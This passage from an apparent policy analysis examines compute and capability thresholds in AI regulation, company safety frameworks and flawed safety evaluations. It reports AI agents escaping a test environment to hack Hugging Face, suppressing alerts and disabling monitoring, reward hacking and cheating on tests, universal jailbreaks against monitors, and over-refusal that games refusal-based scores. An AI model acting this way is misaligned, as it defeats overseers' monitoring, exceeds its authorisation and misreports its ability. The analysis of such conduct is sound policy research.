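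In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a poor proxy may be good enough, depending on what it triggers. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with a model from *process* rules, such as a duty to register it. If a compute threshold triggers only registration, covering a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible beside the possible risks of AI. For stricter rules, they want careful analysis of costs and benefits, but they think computing power or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

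This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, since a register of large models leaves out dangerous small ones. It also applies less well to the EU's duties, because a provider above the European threshold has to evaluate its model and reduce the risks as well as file documents.

### How the number loses its meaning

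Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, training a simple model to classify the pictures in a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost about $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware, but better methods also reduced the number of operations needed. For language models, the research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations, the Californian threshold, would take only 10^25, the European threshold, in a little over two years.

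Developers can therefore build capable models below any fixed threshold, and this gets easier over time.

Ansari reports that the computing used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a threshold that only the leaders once reached, even with models that are ordinary by then. The supercomputer limit had the same problem when desktop computers reached it.

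These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models but also more of the small, capable ones, while lowering it would cover more of both. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would relieve developers whose models are no longer at the frontier, but it wouldn't help a regulator find a dangerous model trained with 10^24.

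The same amount of computing also indicates different levels of risk for different kinds of model. A rule with a single threshold, unlike the revoked American order with its two, treats an operation on protein data as adding as much risk as one on ordinary text.

A model can also become more capable after training, for example when a company connects it to tools and memory or gives it more computing power to answer a question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says it is false that training compute determines capability for the most advanced models. The paper still recommends keeping thresholds as a first screen, which is probably right, because a screen only has to identify models worth examining, and training compute can help with that even if it doesn't fully determine capability.

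### Erosion and avoidance

A threshold *erodes* when the quantity it measures becomes a weaker proxy, even though nobody is trying to get around it. *Avoidance* occurs when someone makes a choice because of where the threshold is. Either can leave a capable model on the unregulated side, and it's impossible to tell which has happened from the number alone.

OpenAI's models are an example of erosion. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that it could get larger improvements from the later stages of training, so it put more effort there and started from a smaller model. That engineering decision would have made sense without any regulation. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so the comparison depends on Epoch's estimates.

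Nvidia's chips are an example of avoidance, and the evidence for it is unusually good. Nvidia already had better chips, but it made weaker versions for a single market soon after the rules for that market changed, and it lowered a parameter that the rules measured.

For training compute, by contrast, there appears to be no documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model under 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a legal duty. Ansari cites a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could do so, but the paper doesn't show that anyone has.

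The lack of known cases is weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen, because avoidance would be hard to detect. A search for bunching needs many precise data points. It worked on over a million exam scores, but only a few dozen developers train models near these thresholds, and many of them don't publish their training compute. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three can't distinguish a model just under 10^25 from one well above it.

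Under the notch model, developers of middling models are more likely to avoid a compute threshold than the leading companies are, though the leading companies' models cause most of the concern. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations could get under the European threshold by cutting its training compute by about a tenth, and might lose little by doing so. A company planning to use 2 × 10^26 would have to cut 95%, and its model would probably no longer compete with the best. In California, the stricter duties also depend on revenue, so a small developer has less to gain from staying under the compute threshold.

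### How regulators have changed the thresholds

The European threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend it but does not adjust it automatically. So far the Commission has mainly clarified what counts toward it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that developers should include the computing they use to generate artificial training data, and should estimate the total before a large training run begins. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This rule covers large modifications but creates another notch, since a company that goes from 30% to 35% generally takes on those duties.

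The United States briefly tried a threshold that would have adjusted automatically. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule restricting exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best one whose parameters were free to download, on the reasoning that there was little point in restricting models weaker than what anyone could already get. As free models improved, the exemption would have covered more models without a new rule. This addressed over-inclusion but did nothing about capable models trained with fewer operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so nobody learned how well it would have worked.

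California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including those that contain the 10^26 figure. The legislature would have to pass any change. California could therefore end up in the same position as the Clinton administration in 2001, when officials knew their measure was out of date but couldn't replace it without a new law.

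## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks: the documentary record

An AI company can change a capability threshold in its own safety framework by publishing a new version, without waiting for a legislature. Companies have loosened their frameworks this way, sometimes just as a model came close to a threshold. They have also held models back because of a threshold. The evidence for both comes mostly from documents the companies wrote.

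### A law that enforces a company's own rules

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, the bill would initially have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. Newsom objected that a law covering only the most advanced models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't require developers to determine that a model is safe.

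Under SB 53, a large developer decides which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards to apply. It breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework. As enacted, the law lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any significant change within 30 days and gives its reasons. Misleading statements about compliance are also violations, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

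Suppose one company promises to monitor all internal use of its strongest model in real time, but its monitoring runs a day late. Another promises only to consider monitoring where appropriate, and does none. Only the first company has broken the law, although it is the more careful of the two. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told reporters much the same thing. Nolan quotes him as saying that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

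Publicity works against this incentive, because customers, journalists and a company's own researchers can see when the company weakens a promise. Industry groups also thought the law would burden developers. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology association, complaining that developers would have to spend significant time and resources on hypothetical risks.

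### How OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's framework defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI can't observe that directly without letting a model attack real targets, so it used three sets of tests, each linked to a skill that serious past attacks required. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares the model's results with its predecessor's.

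| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench: 34 tasks based on real flaws in web software | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range: 15 attacks on simulated networks | Carrying out a whole attack | 8 passed | 12 passed |

OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but rated it High because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI could have argued for the lower rating by citing Irregular, an outside security company, which found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

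OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI linked consistency to CVE-Bench, where the score rose from 87% to 90%, or about three more successes in 102 attempts (three runs of 34 tasks). If that test decided the rating, the later model was very close to the threshold, and OpenAI might have got a rating below High by running the test again. The larger gain on the Cyber Range may have counted for more. Either way, OpenAI accepted a duty that it could plausibly have avoided.

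To meet the duty, OpenAI monitored conversations for dangerous requests, sent some of them to a weaker model, and asked people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. This inconvenienced legitimate customers. On deliberately difficult examples, only about a quarter of the model's answers that the monitor flagged were high-risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged these safeguards sufficient even though testing had found ways around them. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past the monitor whatever the harmful request, and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI argued that such prompts would be hard to find and that its monitoring could still catch people who used them. That may be right,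 but the company didn't publish what result would have led the group to decide otherwise.

### The safeguards that OpenAI left out

The monitor and the identity checks protect against customers who misuse the model. The Midas Project's complaint was about a separate set of safeguards, which protect against the model itself while OpenAI's staff use it. Without them, a model that could break into computers might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework could give the impression that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. It had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

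There is a sensible argument for that reading, since a model that can break into a server but loses track of its plan after 20 minutes is unlikely to run a long secret campaign inside a company. But OpenAI had weak grounds for deciding that the model lacked autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it used proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of computing tasks. In the same system card, it described the Cyber Range results as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy and reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. This doesn't prove the model could pursue its own plans inside OpenAI for weeks, but it makes that harder to rule out.

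OpenAI therefore used two different standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as highly capable at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as not having dangerous levels of autonomy because it had no evidence that it did. If OpenAI had applied the hacking standard to autonomy, it would have needed the extra safeguards, which it wasn't ready to provide. It was reviewing how staff used the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this wouldn't adequately protect against the risks of internal use.

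The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the rules unclear.

OpenAI may have been gaming its own rule, correcting an honest mistake or responding to competition. A company that games a rule tends to reinterpret it to remove a duty when a model is about to trigger that duty. A company that is correcting mistakes should tighten its rules as well as loosen them, including when it has nothing to release. A company that is responding to competition should change its rules to follow what its rivals do, and should be willing to accept a duty that also applies to them.

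The timing fits gaming, since OpenAI clarified the rule in the release documents of the first model it affected, and the clarification removed the duty. But a company trying to avoid duties would more naturally have started by avoiding the High rating. Cost could explain both decisions. OpenAI had already spent months building safeguards against misuse, so the High rating added relatively little to its costs. It had no adequate safeguards for internal use and might have had to delay the model to build them. The notch model would predict this, since the duty to safeguard internal use was expensive and OpenAI avoided it by writing a one-paragraph clarification.

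Honest learning could also explain the timing, because the ambiguity made no practical difference until a model was rated High. The evidence for competitive pressure is weaker. Nolan describes the release as part of an effort to regain OpenAI's lead in AI programming, which gave the company a reason to hurry, but nothing published connects that effort to its reading of the framework. The unequal standards of proof are the best evidence that OpenAI's reading was self-serving, but they aren't good evidence of bad faith, because people often demand more proof of a conclusion they don't want to reach.

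### The state's response

California's attorney general appears to have announced no action on the Midas Project's complaint. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safeguards in dispute in February were meant for models that act against OpenAI's wishes inside its own systems, so the attack showed this risk was real. The attack is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it happened five months later and at least one of the two models involved was unreleased.

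According to the state, the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As enacted, the law makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no deaths or injuries were reported.

In November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, accused the company of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Bonta is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Press accounts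 of the suit don't mention SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In February, OpenAI had used its internal monitoring as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. The October report concerns agents in use months later, but it raises doubts about how much reassurance such monitoring can give. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No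 court has ruled on the claims.

These older laws contain no capability or injury threshold, so they could apply to conduct that SB 53's reporting rule did not cover. In Schauer's terms, they are closer to "Drive safely" than to "Speed Limit 55". They also share the drawback of "Drive safely": a developer can't know beforehand how much monitoring would keep it from being a public nuisance.

### Rewriting the promise

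OpenAI's dispute was over what an existing rule meant, but companies have also rewritten their rules openly. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI promised that before making an adjustment it would confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

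Competitive pressure is the obvious explanation, because the clause applies only when a rival acts. OpenAI's reason for it is also reasonable, since withholding a dangerous ability achieves little if it is already freely available elsewhere. The short-lived US export rule of January 2025 exempted weaker models on the same reasoning. Gaming is harder to show, because OpenAI appears not to have used the clause in any publicly known case.

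The clause could still weaken safeguards across the industry if other developers adopted similar clauses. Suppose three companies each have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10. If one drops to 3, the other two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the first. OpenAI's other conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. The most likely explanation, which Anthropic's published documents can't confirm, is that it took the threshold seriously but reduced the part of the duty that it would have found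 hardest to meet in time. If it had only wanted to avoid its duties, it would have argued that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and if it had only been revising its rules as it learned, it would have had less reason to narrow the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge, in place since 2023, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new version requires it to publish plans for its safety work and regular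 reports on risk.

Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for this change, and the rule depends explicitly on how far ahead the company is. Its point about the tests is also credible. Earlier that month, Anthropic had acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model did so well on most of its automated tests of AI research ability that they could no longer help rule out the next threshold. But this also makes the change look worse, because a company whose tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold might assume that it is above, as OpenAI did with hacking. Anthropic instead removed the most burdensome consequence of being above it.

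Anthropic announced the change openly, so it wasn't deceiving anyone, but whether it was gaming depends on what the pledge was for. Dropping the pledge served the purpose of keeping the world safe if stopping alone really would have made the world less safe. But if the pledge was meant to bind the company when keeping it became difficult, dropping it at that point defeated the purpose. The pledge may well have done some good before then, by giving Anthropic a strong reason to have the ASL-3 protections ready so that it wouldn't have to pause.

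The new rule is also weakest when it matters most. If two companies are level and both have models too dangerous to continue with, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if each would gladly stop as long as the other did. The two companies in Laufer and colleagues' model had the same problem, and a rule binding both solved it.

### What thresholds have cost developers

At least one company has delayed work because of a threshold rather than bend it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger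 security controls. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, it also paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, and less than four weeks after the first warning, it began to release the model to selected organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI built and released Astra but didn't stop OpenAI from releasing it.

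OpenAI could have used the Critical label as advertising, since calling a model critically good at hacking also tells security firms that it is worth buying. But advertising doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, which competitors could use to catch up. OpenAI more plausibly paused because it had learned from the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier that its test environments could fail. That makes it hard to tell how much the threshold contributed, because after such an attack, with officials and the press watching, OpenAI might have paused even if its framework had no Critical level.

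The strongest case of restraint presents the same difficulty. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Giving up a flagship release is expensive, and the decision is hard to explain as gaming or as a response to competition. But the tests found a fault in the model's behaviour, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model is able to do. The case is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a written capability threshold stopped this one.

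In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said that its own stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A company that has already paid for such measures has an obvious interest in making its rivals pay for them, and perhaps in emphasising how much they cost.

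Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added expense could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the measures might also be necessary. But most start-ups are below SB 53's revenue threshold, so they would avoid the expense unless the legislature extended the law's main duties to them. Competition can therefore lead a company to ask for stricter or looser rules, depending on whether its rivals would also have to follow them.

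### Models that never reach a system card

Published documents give the outcome of a decision and the reasons the company chose to make public. When OpenAI cited its Safety Advisory Group's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it didn't say whether anyone in the group had disagreed, or whether members knew how much a delay would cost. The published conclusion could have been the same whether the group was unanimous or divided, and whether it had studied the evidence for a month or an afternoon. The system card also summarises a longer internal report on the safeguards, which OpenAI withheld partly because the details might help attackers. That is a fair reason, but withholding the report leaves outsiders unable to check the judgement. Staff accounts and outside audits can fill some of these gaps.

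Unreleased models are a larger gap, and they could bias the record in either direction. Suppose a company trains five models and abandons two because they crossed a threshold whose safety requirements it couldn't meet. It releases the other three, each with a document explaining why the model was safe enough. Someone who read only those documents might conclude that thresholds don't work, although they had stopped two of the five models. GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because the press found out about it.

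A company could also avoid a threshold well before it wrote a system card. It might test several versions of a model and release one that scored just below the threshold, or stop testing once it had a convenient result. Companies release too few models for bunching of scores just below the threshold to reveal this, and they change the tests from one model to the next. OpenAI added new scenarios to its Cyber Range for GPT-5.3-Codex, as it had for several earlier models. It was probably right to do so, because old tests get too easy, but changing the tests makes a long series of comparable scores impossible.

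The California lawsuit may reveal some of the missing material. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents. In an American civil case each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other, so the state may get the emails and draft assessments that companies leave out of system cards. Much of that material could remain confidential, and the public might never see it if the case settles before trial.

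## Safety evaluations as measures: what test results show

Even if California obtained every draft assessment in OpenAI's files, it would still have to work out what the test scores mean. Developers can distort a score by choosing which results to publish, by training a model on the questions or by using a test that is too easy. The model can also distort it, by exploiting the scoring or by behaving differently when it recognises a test. A law that forbids companies to hide results does not address distortion by the model, which can occur even when everyone at the company is honest.

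### Publishing the best of ten

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LM Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries during the study period.

Private testing lets a company benefit from chance by publishing only its best result. Suppose it submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,300, and chance typically moves each result about 20 points up or down. The highest of the ten will average about 1,331, so the company gains about 31 points without improving the model. The site's ranking formula assumes that nobody selects results this way.

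In the study's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, users would prefer a model with a 100-point lead in about 64% of comparisons. Some of that gain could be genuine, because if the variants differ in quality, the top scorer will usually be one of the better ones. But the researchers also submitted variants to the real site and concluded that a company could gain an advantage even from models that were identical or nearly identical.

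According to findings quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the site also showed users proprietary models more often than open ones, which anyone can download, and removed fewer proprietary models. Companies that kept their models private therefore learned more about what the site's voters like. That helps them please those voters but doesn't necessarily make their models better at anything else.

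The site's policy allowed all this. A developer could do the same under a safety law that required it to report a test result but not the number of times it ran the test. Suppose a legal duty applies to models that score 50 or more. If a model's true score is 52 and its measured score varies by chance by about 2 points from run to run, the lowest of ten runs will average about 49.

### Faulty tests and familiar questions

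SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. Developers routinely quoted their scores when they released models, and OpenAI considers tracking this kind of skill an important part of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

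OpenAI audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that checked for something the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another case, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked repairs to three.

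In total, 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show that one model was better than another.

Some models passed flawed tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests happened to require. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public code, so this doesn't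 show that anyone cheated.

Flawed tests lower scores and familiar questions raise them, so nobody can correct a score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public problems, the best models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Software engineers judged 249 problems to be broken, while human-supervised AI agents found 200.

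If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Lenient tests may account for some of these passes, since the engineers thought that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests would accept an incomplete fix. Models may also have passed some by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

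OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for tests that rejected its models' correct answers, though to its credit, it also published evidence that made its own scores look inflated. A developer has no such reason to look for faults in a test of dangerous ability when its model scores low. If a test of hacking skill rejected correct answers as often as the audited part of SWE-bench Verified did, a dangerous model could score below a threshold without anyone intending it.

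### Refusing everything

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and testers count only refusals of the harmful ones. A model that refuses all 200 requests gets a perfect score, although it is useless. It scores higher than a model that refuses 95 of the harmful requests and answers 95 of the harmless ones.

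In November 2026 Anthropic criticised this measure and several other common testing practices. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on "a set of evals someone built". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every such question could score well on a refusal-based test but would leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Anthropic recommends that developers measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

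The following month, Artificial Analysis launched an index that does this. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as a measure of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, which removes the reward for refusing everything. The index also tests whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks. But any combined score depends on a judgement about how many refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one harmful answer, and that number should probably be much higher for questions about pathogens than for questions about insults.

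Tests that use single questions can also make a model look safer than it is. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, then gradually steers the conversation towards planning a romance scam. Each question might seem harmless alone, so Anthropic simulates whole conversations and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. A model with a 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations, even if the user made no progress in persuading it.

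Developers often use another AI model to grade the answers, which adds another proxy. The grader may mark a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though the rest contains the harmful information. Training a model against such a grader could lead it to add more warnings.

### Models that exploit the scoring

Reward hacking used to be a problem mostly in games such as the boat race, but it now affects the tests that developers and regulators rely on. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. The models hadn't misunderstood what users wanted, because they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

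On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing its own measurements of this behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives these rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
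| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The announcement from Gray Swan (2026) gives slightly different figures, with the lowest rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. It lists a partly different set of models and does not mention GPT-6.2 Astra.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to come from rounding or chance, but the low rates are less certain than they look. Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly to get a rate of 0.8%, since one case in 25 single runs would be 4%. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but not how it behaves in other scenarios. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. By that rule, a model that cheated in none of 25 scenarios might still cheat in up to 12% of similar ones.

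CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, produced quite different numbers. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok or Gemini on both benchmarks, but the results for OpenAI seem to conflict. OpenAI's models took the top four places on Gray Swan's scenarios. On CheatBench, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest rate, 39%, so any OpenAI model tested must have cheated at least that often. The companies may have released better models between the two tests, or the tests may have offered different opportunities to cheat.

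Test results can also depend on the instructions a model is given. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating effectively. A tester could therefore get a lower cheating rate by adding one sentence to the task, which would be misleading unless customers' instructions normally included that sentence.

A model that does well on one kind of safety test may do badly on another. Gray Swan also measured *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the hardest to compromise this way, but another Google model had one of the worst reward-hacking rates. A regulator who wanted a single safety score would have to decide how much weight to give each test.

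Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Google and xAI are customers too, so being a customer evidently doesn't guarantee a good result. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Kolter's board seat is still a reason for someone else to repeat the result for OpenAI.

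iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. The tracker's results will be a target for developers who join that race. If they train a model on situations like Gray Swan's, the model might learn not to cheat at all, or it might learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan checks for. Its measured cheating rate would fall in both cases, so testers would need new scenarios to tell which it had learned.

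### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

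METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task forbade. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

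The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Every row describes the same model and the same attempts. To see how the scoring can matter so much, suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded on 40% of the tasks, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If the tester excludes the cheating attempts, it succeeded on four out of seven, or 57%, so its time horizon is above 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figure is 70%. METR's set has few very long tasks,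 so reclassifying a handful of attempts can change the estimate a lot. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the threshold by METR's standard method and well above it by either of the others. Without falsifying a result or running another test, the developer could avoid the requirement just by arguing for METR's standard scoring rule over the other reasonable ones.

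The legislature could settle the argument by writing a scoring rule into the law, but each rule would have a bad side effect. Under METR's standard rule, a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for it. More cheating therefore lowers the model's measured ability and may reduce the duties that apply, which is the reverse of what a safety law should encourage. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for programming skills it may not have. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both problems but can leave too little evidence for a conclusion.

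How to score cheating on a test depends on what the threshold is for. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure. A regulator worried about hacking should pay close attention to a model that can extract hidden code from a test environment, because that is a kind of hacking, even though the task was meant to measure something else.

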